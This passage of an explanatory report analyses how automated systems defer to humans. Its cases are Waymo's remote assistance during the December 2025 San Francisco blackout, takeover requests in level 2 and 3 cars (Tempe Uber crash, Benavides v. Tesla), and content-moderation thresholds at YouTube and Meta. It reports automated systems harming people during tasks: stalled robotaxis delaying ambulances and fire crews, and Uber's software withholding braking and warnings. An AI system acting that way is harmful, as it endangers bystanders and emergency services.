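| Immobilizations | Yes |
| Hard braking on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more | No, only testing |
| Crashes | Yes |
| Miles driven | Yes |

An immobilization is a stop in an active traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it away, in person or remotely. The report must include how long the car stood there and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle or standing on rail tracks. These reports cover harm to other road users that disengagement reports missed. But if a car blocks a lane for five minutes, gets advice from a remote assistant and then drives on by itself, the stop doesn't count. The count therefore includes only stops that remote assistance failed to resolve.

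The DMV also requires the assistants to have training and a valid driver's license. The department told the Assembly committee that a foreign license is enough, so Waymo can keep its staff in the Philippines. Since July 1, operators have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. In terms of the cost rule, this limit makes operators pay for staff so that police and fire crews wait less. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that the department can now limit the size of a company's fleet.

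### What the public can still learn

None of the DMV's new measures gives the deferral rate. The closest public figure is the CPUC's count of assisted stops, which exists because of a separate rule. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* expanded what companies must report about stoppages, when a car is standing still but should be moving. So the public can learn that Waymo's assistants in California help a stopped car about four times per 100 rides, even though Waymo declined to give Markey any rate.

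The true deferral rate must be higher, by an unknown amount, because cars also send requests while moving. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile had fallen materially over time, but the rate of assisted stops didn't change between the second and third quarters of 2026. Both can be true if requests fell before then, or if the drop was mainly in requests that don't involve a stop.

The count may also include help the car did not need. In a filing to the CPUC, Waymo asked whether assistance during a stop was necessary for the car to proceed. Waymo also maintained its claims that stoppage data in its quarterly reports are confidential. Under the CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, a company that makes such a claim submits a second version of the report for the public, with the data replaced by "REDACTED".

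The published total doesn't show whether the assistants were right. If the Austin school bus incident had happened in California, the total could have included the Waymo's stop as another case in which remote assistance got a car moving again.

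## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. That evening the requests came in faster than the assistants could answer them.

### How the cars got stuck

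Waymo (2026) told the CPUC in a filing that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. The city's records include at least one exception. Firefighters who reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it to let other crews in, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed for the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

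At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal. Cars waiting for an answer stayed put, some at intersections. A Waymo manager later told a city hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco that the company didn't stop service at once because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. Waymo suspended rides at 5:55 p.m. and told the cars to park or return to their depots. Most complaints to the city came between 6 and 8 p.m., presumably because cars on their way to park still had to get through dark intersections and gridlock.

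Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Only 829 Waymos drove in the area, so the average was nearly two stops per car, but several accounts misreported the stops as 1,500 stalled cars. Some stops were in ordinary traffic jams. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo reported 62 retrievals in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), while the San Francisco County Transportation Authority counts at least 63. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved, but the city has records of at least four such incidents.

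The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully. Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four successful crossings.

At two minutes each, the stops add up to at least 53 hours. The true total could be far higher, but Waymo treats the durations as confidential. In early January it also withheld the number of stops, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released that number three weeks later.

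### Why the queue grew

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly such a queue builds up. Suppose ten assistants serve an area and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal evening ten requests arrive each minute and cars hardly wait. Then the signals fail and 25 arrive each minute. The backlog now grows by five cars a minute:

| Minutes since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for the next car to ask |
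|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 2.5 minutes |
| 30 | 150 | 7.5 minutes |
| 60 | 300 | 15 minutes |

If requests returned to normal after an hour, the assistants would need another half hour to clear the backlog, but only five minutes if requests returned to normal after ten. This supports the view of Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune, who called the event an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after the surge began.

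The table overstates the backlog in a long blackout, because a stopped car sends no new requests. If the 25 requests a minute come from 500 cars, the queue levels off at 100 cars and a five-minute wait, because the 400 cars still moving send only 20 requests a minute, which the assistants can handle. But congestion can lengthen the delays. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a car that gets an answer may still be unable to move until the car in front gets one too. He speculated that poor systems for ranking and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. Waymo has since told the city that it created a triage system.

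On an ordinary day, cars need help for unrelated reasons, so the number of requests is fairly predictable. An operator that expects 100 requests in ten minutes will very rarely get more than 130, and a modest margin of spare staff is enough. In a blackout, hundreds of cars need help at once for the same reason. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, 2019) models remote support for driverless cars as a queue in which requests arrive in large batches, and bases staffing on the chance that demand exceeds capacity. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) estimates that 19,072 remote operators could handle normal demand if US driving were fully automated, but could not cope with an emergency that produced 147,000 requests at once.

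### Who did the waiting

The city's filing gives the best account of the delays, though it has no figures for riders or other drivers:

| Who waited | What happened |
|---|---|
| An ambulance crew and the person who needed them | A stopped Waymo delayed the ambulance by 40 minutes |
| Firefighters | Waymos obstructed crews responding to two fires |
| 911 dispatchers | They spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, including one call of 53 minutes |
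| Bus and tram passengers | Waymos blocked public transit seven times, once for 41 minutes |
| Other drivers | They had to steer around cars stopped in intersections |
| Waymo's riders | The company has not said how many were in stopped cars |

Staff identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The city thinks these records miss many incidents, because its workers were too busy to write reports. It also concedes that it can't cleanly separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut.

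Dispatchers were already handling about 40% more 911 calls than usual, and the fire department had 58% more calls. At 5:46 p.m., while a dispatcher was on hold about a Waymo blocking the way to a fire, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted the company's co-chief executive about the same street. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) reports five such messages in three hours. It was the second time the city had needed a text from the mayor to get a response. In June 2025, dispatchers had called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting effective help.

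Smith argues that police, fire and ambulance crews in places like San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" driverless cars, both during development and in service. The subsidy in wages was small that evening. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, the dispatchers' time on the phone would have cost $260. But the company also avoids paying its own staff to stand by for rare emergencies. Ten roadside workers on standby around the clock at $30 an hour would cost about $2.6 million a year. As of August 2026, state law didn't require companies to send anyone to the scene (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*).

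Waymo reports that its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers do. If that figure is right, the fleet may save first responders work over a year by reducing the demand for ambulances. Answering the phone during a blackout would still cost Waymo little.

At the hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives apologized. Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response, said that Waymo "takes full responsibility for the communication gaps that occurred that evening". Cooper couldn't say how many people Waymo had added to handle surges, and a colleague said that having assistants abroad had made no difference. In its filing, Waymo had told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's new rules.

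### Better judgement or a lower threshold

Waymo changed the confirmation checks within days. It wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it had set them up "out of an abundance of caution" during early deployment and was refining them "to match our current scale". Its cars will receive information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". According to the later filing, this reduces the number of requests.

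Information about an outage can help a car judge whether a traffic signal is dark. Suppose the car sees no lit lamp, either because the power is off or because glare is hiding a lit one. If one signal in 1,000 is dark on an ordinary day, and the car misses a lit lamp one time in 1,000, the two explanations are about equally likely and the car has good reason to ask. In a blackout zone where nine signals in ten are dark, the chance that the lamp is lit falls to about one in 9,000. The car can then stop asking without changing its confidence threshold.

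But the car also has to judge whether cross traffic will give way, and knowing about the blackout helps much less with that. The phrase about scale may also point to a lower threshold. A larger fleet doesn't make an intersection any safer for a single car, but it gives the company more experience to learn from and sends the assistants more requests when the lights go out.

During a surge, it can be right to let cars proceed with less confidence. Suppose a wrong decision to cross costs $10,000 on average and a request for help normally costs 30 cents in staff time and waiting. Under the cost rule, the car should ask when the chance that crossing is wrong exceeds 0.003%, leaving aside the human assistant's own errors. If a request during a blackout leaves the car in an intersection for ten minutes and costs everyone a total of $50, that cutoff rises to 0.5%. William Riggs, an engineering professor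 at the University of San Francisco, similarly argues that the jams could have cleared if the cars had been free to proceed without the human check.

The 7,000 successful crossings offer some support for Riggs. If none of them led to a crash, the underlying crash rate is probably below one in 2,300 crossings. But the 7,000 apparently include crossings that an assistant confirmed. The cars presumably made only the easier crossings alone, so the record is weak evidence of what would happen if they made the harder ones without asking for confirmation.

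Outsiders could tell better judgement from a lower threshold only if they knew, for each dark signal, the car's confidence level, whether it requested help, what the assistant answered and what happened next. If judgement has improved, requests should fall without any rise in mistakes at comparable intersections. Crashes are too rare for this test. Detecting a rise from one crash in 10,000 crossings to two would take roughly 235,000 crossings with each version of the software, or more than 30 blackouts like this one. Near misses and failures to give way would show a difference sooner. Waymo could also run both versions on recordings from December 20 and have people examine the crossings where only the old version would have requested help. If assistants approved nearly all of those crossings that night, the checks added delay and prevented few errors.

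Cars can also proceed when they should stop. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, 2026, after its cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said the latest construction-zone incident caused no collisions or injuries. There is no evidence that it was related to the blackout update.

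### Thirty seconds to reach a person

California passed a law about the hotline problem before the blackout, but it did not take effect until July 2026. *AB 1777* (CalMatters, 2024) requires operators to run an emergency phone line and fit each car with a two-way voice device, so that first responders can reach a remote human within 30 seconds. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the line must be free for public agencies, and the person who answers must be able to disable the car, move it as directed or let an official move it.

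To comply, a company needs enough staff to cover its busiest hour, which needn't cost much. The 31 calls came over about five hours, an average of one every ten minutes. Keeping five extra people on the phones around the clock would cost under $900,000 a year at $20 an hour, compared with the estimated $12 million for remote assistants.

Moving the cars is harder than answering calls about them. At 5:28 p.m. staff first called Waymo about the car blocking the ambulance, and at 5:55 p.m. they were still asking when a field team would arrive. A company could answer every call in 30 seconds and still leave an ambulance stuck. The DMV's April rules also require companies to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of a message from officials, according to Inside Global Tech. On December 20 the city sent such messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. about the fire on Grant Avenue, where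 a Waymo was still blocking the street at 5:43 p.m.

A new state law penalizes robotaxi companies for long obstructions. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), from July 2028 companies must have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions and send technicians immediately when first responders ask. Cities can sue for penalties and keep the money. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reports that the penalties apply when a car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes. A delay like the ambulance's would probably qualify, but companies would pay nothing for shorter delays.

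An earlier draft of the law would have required one remote worker for every three cars. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that this ratio does not reflect how often cars need help. For a fleet of 3,000 cars, the rule would require 1,000 people on duty instead of 70 and raise the estimated cost of assistance from 59 cents to about $8.40 a ride. The state's summary of the final law includes no ratio.

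Neither Waymo nor the state appears to have published answer times for the hotline, so it is unclear whether operators comply with the 30-second rule. Ten days after the rule took effect, first responders were still complaining of blocked routes and delays, and a city supervisor was proposing fines, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). Those complaints don't show how quickly companies answered the hotline. SB 1246 will require companies to report how fast their technicians arrive and how they respond to officials' requests, and will require the DMV to publish summaries.

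### Later stoppages

The next mass stoppage came on July 4, 2026, three days after the 30-second rule took effect. Dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after the fireworks, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that some ran out of battery while idling and blocked the road for hours. The mayor then asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

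*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that on November 18, several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused jams, and Waymo paused its service. Marking blackout zones for the cars would not have helped in either case, because the signals weren't the problem.

Taking robotaxis off the road early works whatever the cause of the disruption. Five days after the flooding, Waymo and the mayor announced a pause before the storms forecast for Thanksgiving week, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). During a pause, Waymo loses fares and its riders must travel another way, but no ambulance has to wait behind a stopped robotaxi.

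## Cars that hand control back to the driver

A Waymo taxi can get help from an employee in an office, but a privately owned car leaves difficult situations to the customer in the driver's seat, who isn't paid for the work and may be liable for a mistake.

At "level 2" on the industry's automation scale, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road at all times and step in whenever the software goes wrong, with or without a warning. Tesla's Autopilot works this way. At "level 3", the car drives alone under certain conditions and the driver may look away. If the car reaches the limit of those conditions, it issues a takeover request, and the driver has a few seconds to respond. A level 3 car therefore defers particular cases to the driver, while a level 2 car relies on the driver to catch its errors throughout the trip.

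### The price of looking away

Drivers have a stronger motive to pay attention than a clerk checking suitcase claims, because a crash can kill them. But the risk of any single glance away from the road shrinks as the software improves. If, to use invented figures, a level 2 car needs its driver to prevent a crash once every 20,000 miles and a crash costs the driver $100,000, then a five-second look at a phone at 60 mph covers a twelfth of a mile and costs the driver 42 cents on average. If the car needs the driver to prevent a crash only once every million miles, the same look costs less than a cent.

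Cars that hand control back to the driver present the human-AI contracting paradox, except that the driver isn't paid. A carmaker therefore can't offer a bonus for each caught error, as an employer can to a reviewer, and relies on alarms and warnings instead. The driver also takes account of losses to people outside the car only as far as conscience and the law require.

### How long a takeover takes

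The driver of a level 3 car doesn't have to watch for errors, but when the car hands back control, the driver may have to look up from a film, work out what is happening and start driving. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control at 70 mph, with no emergency and no deadline. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when people had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they were busy with another task. The slowest took more than 25 seconds, enough time for a car at that speed to travel about half a mile.

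Drivers take back control faster when the situation is urgent. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies, many of them of urgent situations, and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. *"Take over!"* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) compared five seconds' warning with seven and found that drivers with less time decided sooner but generally drove worse.

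Drivers also need time to drive well again after they take the wheel. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. Most of these experiments used simulators, where people expect something to happen. A commuter an hour into an uneventful trip may well be slower.

### The Tempe crash and the moral crumple zone

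On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and never identified her as a pedestrian. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. It then waited one second before responding, a delay Uber had built in to avoid braking for false alarms. The warning to the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

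Vasquez had been looking at a phone, and the board named that inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak safety management as a contributing factor. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving and had cut the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

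In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human closest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, even with little control over it, and so protect the technology and the company behind it. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The idea only partly fits the Tempe crash. A driver watching the road could have braked, so there was some basis for blaming the driver. But Uber chose how much warning the driver would get, and 0.2 seconds is less than a tenth of the average takeover time. If the alarm had sounded 5.6 seconds before impact, even a distracted driver would probably have had time to brake. Uber paid a settlement to members of Herzberg's family, but only the driver faced criminal charges.

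### Benavides v. Tesla

In 2025 a Florida jury had to divide the blame for a crash between Tesla and its customer George McGee. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo on April 25, 2019, with Autopilot engaged, when he dropped a phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had a foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed.

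The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three safeguards: a block on using Autopilot on roads like that one, camera-based checks that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside its lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists these arguments and disputes them. The first two safeguards would have made the system hand control back earlier or more often.

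On August 1, 2025, the jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses, at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. According to the law firm WSHB, this was the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

Tesla's part of the compensatory damages is 33% of $129 million, or $42.57 million. With the punitive award it owes $242.57 million, which is 188% of the victims' loss. Tesla and its supporters want the appeal court to reduce that, and the possible outcomes differ widely:

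| Outcome | Tesla pays | Share of the $129 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | $242.6 million | 188% |
| Punitive award cut to three times Tesla's part | $170.3 million | 132% |
| Punitive award cut to the same amount as Tesla's part | $85.1 million | 66% |
| No punitive award | $42.6 million | 33% |
| Verdict reversed | Nothing | 0% |

Suppose camera monitoring costs $100 a car and prevents one such crash for every million cars sold. It then prevents $129 of harm per car, so it is worth fitting. If Tesla pays only its 33% share, the monitoring saves it $43 a car, and it leaves the camera out. With the punitive award, Tesla would save $243 a car and fit one. Assigning part of the fault to the driver reduces what Tesla pays, even though a better design would prevent just as many deaths.

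Tesla would pay more than the total loss if every such crash led to an award this large, but many victims settle for less, lose or never sue. If Tesla paid at this rate after one comparable crash in five and nothing after the rest, it would bear 38% of the loss on average, and the camera would save it only about $49 a car. To bear the whole loss on average, it would need to pay at this rate after slightly more than half of these crashes.

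Tesla seems to have expected to pay less. It turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). Leaving aside legal fees and reputation, that made sense only if Tesla put the chance of a verdict like this one below about 25%.

Victims also need evidence of what the software did, and the maker often holds it. Tesla denied to the plaintiffs that certain data from the crash existed, but an independent researcher managed to retrieve it, and in October 2025 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, sanctioned the company for "willful" violations.

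In February 2026 Bloom upheld the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla (2026) filed its appeal on March 16 and told investors it had set aside only an "immaterial" sum. The full amount would be about half of Tesla's profit for the first three months of the year. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or cut the punitive award. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending.

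Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, and part of the dispute is over which compensatory figure to use. Bloom used the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million in punitive damages. The Chamber says the cap should be based on Tesla's $42.57 million share, which would make it $127.7 million. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

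### Drivers who chose the system

Tesla's supporters object that nobody made McGee use Autopilot or look away from the road. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns against large punitive awards, points out that Tesla repeatedly warned drivers to pay attention and that McGee admitted looking down, reaching for the phone and speeding. The Chamber adds that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that manufacturers have no duty to warn people of obvious dangers.

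Some crashes support this objection. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Holding drivers liable also gives them a reason to watch the road, and that reason would be weaker if carmakers paid for everything.

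But the driver's consent can't settle a claim by Benavides's family or by Angulo, because Benavides and Angulo were standing outside the car and had not agreed to anything. A company's other messages can also undercut its warnings. In a 2016 video, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In a separate California case, a federal judge found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading".

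That case also shows how little a carmaker may know about the driver it relies on. Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in 2023 when a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck parked across a freeway with its lights flashing. Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes, and data from the car reportedly showed that he had generally kept contact with the steering wheel. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* (2026) points out that a hand on the wheel doesn't prove the driver was looking at the road. Tesla settled on undisclosed terms less than two months before the trial, so no jury will weigh the design against the warnings.

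The Chamber's best argument, about innovation, is that Tesla could have reduced its liability by selling a car with no driver assistance at all. A maker pays for some of the crashes its system contributes to and earns nothing directly from the ones it prevents, so high awards could keep useful features off the market. This is a stronger reason to worry about the size of awards than to reject the camera, which would have left Autopilot available to drivers who were watching the road.

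### Makers that take responsibility

Mercedes-Benz took the opposite approach with Drive Pilot, the first level 3 system on sale in the US. The company said it would take responsibility for the driving while the system was in control, as long as the owner met the duties of a level 3 driver. After a takeover request, the driver had ten seconds to respond before the car began to stop by itself. Ten seconds is also the usual minimum in the United Nations rules for such systems.

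In *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, Dnistran reports that the system worked only on certain freeways in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph, by day and in good weather. It cost $2,500 a year. A driver who used it in slow traffic for half an hour on each of 230 working days would have paid about $22 for each hour they could look away from the road.

Mercedes paused Drive Pilot in January 2026 and left it out of the updated S-Class, its flagship sedan. Consumer Reports lists it as not currently offered on that model, and heise online, in *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*, expects it not to return in this generation. The replacement system handles city streets as well as highways, but the driver has to watch the road and is always responsible.

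For the maker, the change also saves money on hardware. A level 3 car has to keep driving safely while the driver gets ready to take over, so it needs backup systems for steering, braking and power. WardsAuto reports that the new system lacks them, so an attentive driver has to serve as the backup. Mercedes blamed state-by-state regulation and the small benefit to customers, and the savings don't prove that it wanted to escape liability. It says it is working on a level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph. At that speed a car covers about 360 meters in ten seconds, twice as far as at 40 mph, so the system has to anticipate trouble much further ahead.

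Other carmakers are still working on such cars. General Motors plans to introduce "eyes-off" driving on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and then extend it to gasoline SUVs and pickups (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Volkswagen has a permit to test level 3 driving in the Chinese city of Hefei and hopes to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*).

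### The British Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, usually the maker, answerable to regulators for how an authorised car drives itself. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. That person must still stay fit to take over and remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

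The car can end this arrangement with a "transition demand", the Act's term for a takeover request. The demand must be noticeable and give the user enough time to prepare and take control. The immunity lasts until the user takes over or that time runs out. After that, a user who ignored the demand is responsible like any other driver, but the car must still be able to deal safely with the user's failure to respond, for instance by stopping.

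The immunity covers criminal law. An injured person claims compensation from the car's insurer under a 2018 act, and the insurer can try to recover the money from the maker. The 2024 Act also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised car as self-driving, which would put a name like "Autopilot" under scrutiny.

Most of this still depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow trials of driverless taxis from spring 2026 and aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no private driver has the immunity yet.

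### Late requests and frequent ones

When a maker will want its cars to ask the driver to take over depends partly on when responsibility shifts to the driver. Suppose a car approaches a closed lane with a 10% chance that it can't merge. It can ask the driver ten seconds ahead, or wait until two seconds ahead, when it will know whether it needs help. Suppose also that each request causes the driver $1 worth of inconvenience and costs the maker 20 cents in lost renewals, and that a crash costs $100,000. Drivers given ten seconds' notice crash once in 10,000 takeovers, and those given two seconds' notice crash once in 20.

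Asking early costs $11 in total and waiting costs about $500. But if responsibility passes to the driver at the moment of the request, the maker pays 20 cents for asking early and 2 cents for waiting, so it waits. Under a rule like the British one, the maker is still responsible for a crash two seconds after the request. Waiting then costs the maker about $500 too, provided the insurer recovers the money. Even a 5% share of the loss would make the maker ask early.

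How often the car asks is a separate matter. The cost rule assumed that the party setting the cutoff bears the same share of a loss whoever caused it, which is no longer true here. If the maker bears a share *s_A* of losses while the car drives and *s_H* after the driver takes over, and each request costs it *k*, it will want the car to ask when

*p* > *k*/(*s_A L*) + (*s_H*/*s_A*)*q*

Keep the same costs, and suppose that on an ordinary stretch of road a driver who takes over has a 2 in 100,000 chance of crashing:

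| What the maker bears | The car asks above an error chance of |
|---|---|
| Every cost, including the driver's bother | 3.2 in 100,000 |
| 5% of any crash, whoever is driving | 6 in 100,000 |
| All crashes before the handover, none after | 0.2 in 100,000 |
| All crashes, before and after | 2.2 in 100,000 |

The second row resembles a level 2 car whose driver takes most of the blame. The maker has too little reason to interrupt the driver, which is roughly what the plaintiffs in Florida alleged. The third row resembles level 3 and the British Act. There, the maker would hand over control at the slightest doubt, even to a driver more likely to crash than the software.

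Customers pay for the time they don't spend driving, which gives makers a reason not to hand control back too often. In June 2025, Mercedes-Benz USA updated Drive Pilot to make it available in more situations, including certain construction zones (Mercedes-Benz USA, 2025). But although customers notice interruptions, they are unlikely to notice a slightly higher chance of crashing after each one. If drivers need 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering, a ten-second transition leaves them liable for about half a minute in which the handover is still a danger. If makers had to share the losses from crashes in that half minute, they would have less reason to hand over control when the car would drive more safely.

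## Content moderation: reviewers, removals and appeals

When a car returns control to the driver, the carmaker gets free help from a customer. Social media platforms also get free help from their customers, because they can leave a doubtful post online until a user reports it. Platforms pay their reviewers, but most of the loss from moderation mistakes falls on people who see a harmful post or have a harmless one removed.

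### Two thresholds and an unpaid lookout

Software called a classifier scores each new post by how likely it is to break the platform's rules. The platform automatically removes posts with high scores, leaves posts with low scores online, and sends the ones in between to a reviewer, called a moderator in this industry. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes this two-threshold system as existing practice.

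Suppose that a harmful post does $2 of harm to the people who see it, that removing a harmless one costs its author $1, and that a reviewer who is always right costs 10 cents a post. By the cost rule, a post should stay up unread if its chance of breaking the rules is below 5%, because the expected harm is then less than 10 cents. Above 90%, automatic removal is cheapest. A platform that bears only part of both losses sends fewer posts to reviewers:

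| Share of the harm the platform bears | Leaves up below | Removes automatically above |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 90% |
| Half | 10% | 80% |
| A quarter | 20% | 60% |
| A tenth | 33% | 33% |

In the last row the two thresholds meet, and no post ever reaches a person.

The platform can also wait for users to report posts before reviewing them. Suppose there are 1,000 posts, each with a 10% chance of being harmful, so about 100 are harmful. If users report 60 of the harmful posts, after those posts have done half their damage, along with 40 harmless ones, the platform pays for only 100 reviews.

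| What the platform does | Total cost | Cost to a platform that bears a quarter of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews all 1,000 posts | $100 | $100 |
| Waits for reports | $150 | $45 |
| Leaves everything up | $200 | $50 |
| Removes everything | $900 | $225 |

Reviewing every post is the best policy when all costs count, but this platform does better to wait for reports. Its users do the searching without pay, and have to see the harmful posts in order to find them. (The table leaves out the time they spend reporting.)

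A harmful post that stays online while it waits for a reviewer keeps doing harm. In Lykouris and Weng's model, each post gets views only for a limited time, so a review that comes after that prevents no harm.

### YouTube without its reviewers

In March 2020, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home because of the pandemic. It could either let more harmful videos stay up or rely on software that would remove too many harmless ones. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose the software.

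| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Of those, for violent extremism | About 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | About 41,000 | 161,000 |

The removal totals come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020). Most of the other information comes from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

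A platform with no reviewers has to remove or keep each doubtful post. With the invented figures above, it should remove any post with more than a 33% chance of being harmful. If the harm is nine times the author's loss, the threshold falls to 10%. YouTube did something similar. According to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter*, it accepted lower accuracy for child safety and violent extremism, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

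The near-doubling of total removals overstates the effect of losing reviewers, because removals were unusually low in the first quarter of 2020. In the second quarter of 2019, when its reviewers were at work, YouTube had removed 9 million videos, and software flagged 87% of them first. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that this share was 95% in the second quarter of 2020.

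The success rate of appeals is better evidence that accuracy fell. Creators appealed against nearly the same share of removals in both quarters, 2.7% and 2.9%, but they won twice as often. YouTube also made appealing easier and stopped issuing strikes (formal warnings that can lead to the loss of a channel) for videos that no person had reviewed, and both changes could have affected who appealed. Without a strike, a creator had less to gain from an appeal. But dropping the strikes also meant that a wrong removal did less harm, which is a sensible adjustment when the software is going to make more of them.

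YouTube began bringing reviewers back in September. It reported about 7.9 million removals for the third quarter, fewer than in the same quarter a year earlier or during the months without reviewers.

### Meta asks for more confidence

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moved its thresholds the other way in January 2025. In December 2024 it was removing millions of posts a day, and it estimated that one or two in ten of those removals were mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company kept searching for illegal and severe violations itself but relied more on user reports for lesser ones. It also turned off some of its least accurate systems and raised the confidence the others needed to remove a post.

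Meta also required several layers of review before some removals. FIRE, a US free-speech group that welcomed the changes, understood that every removal would need several human reviewers to agree, but Meta's report limits this requirement to "some cases".

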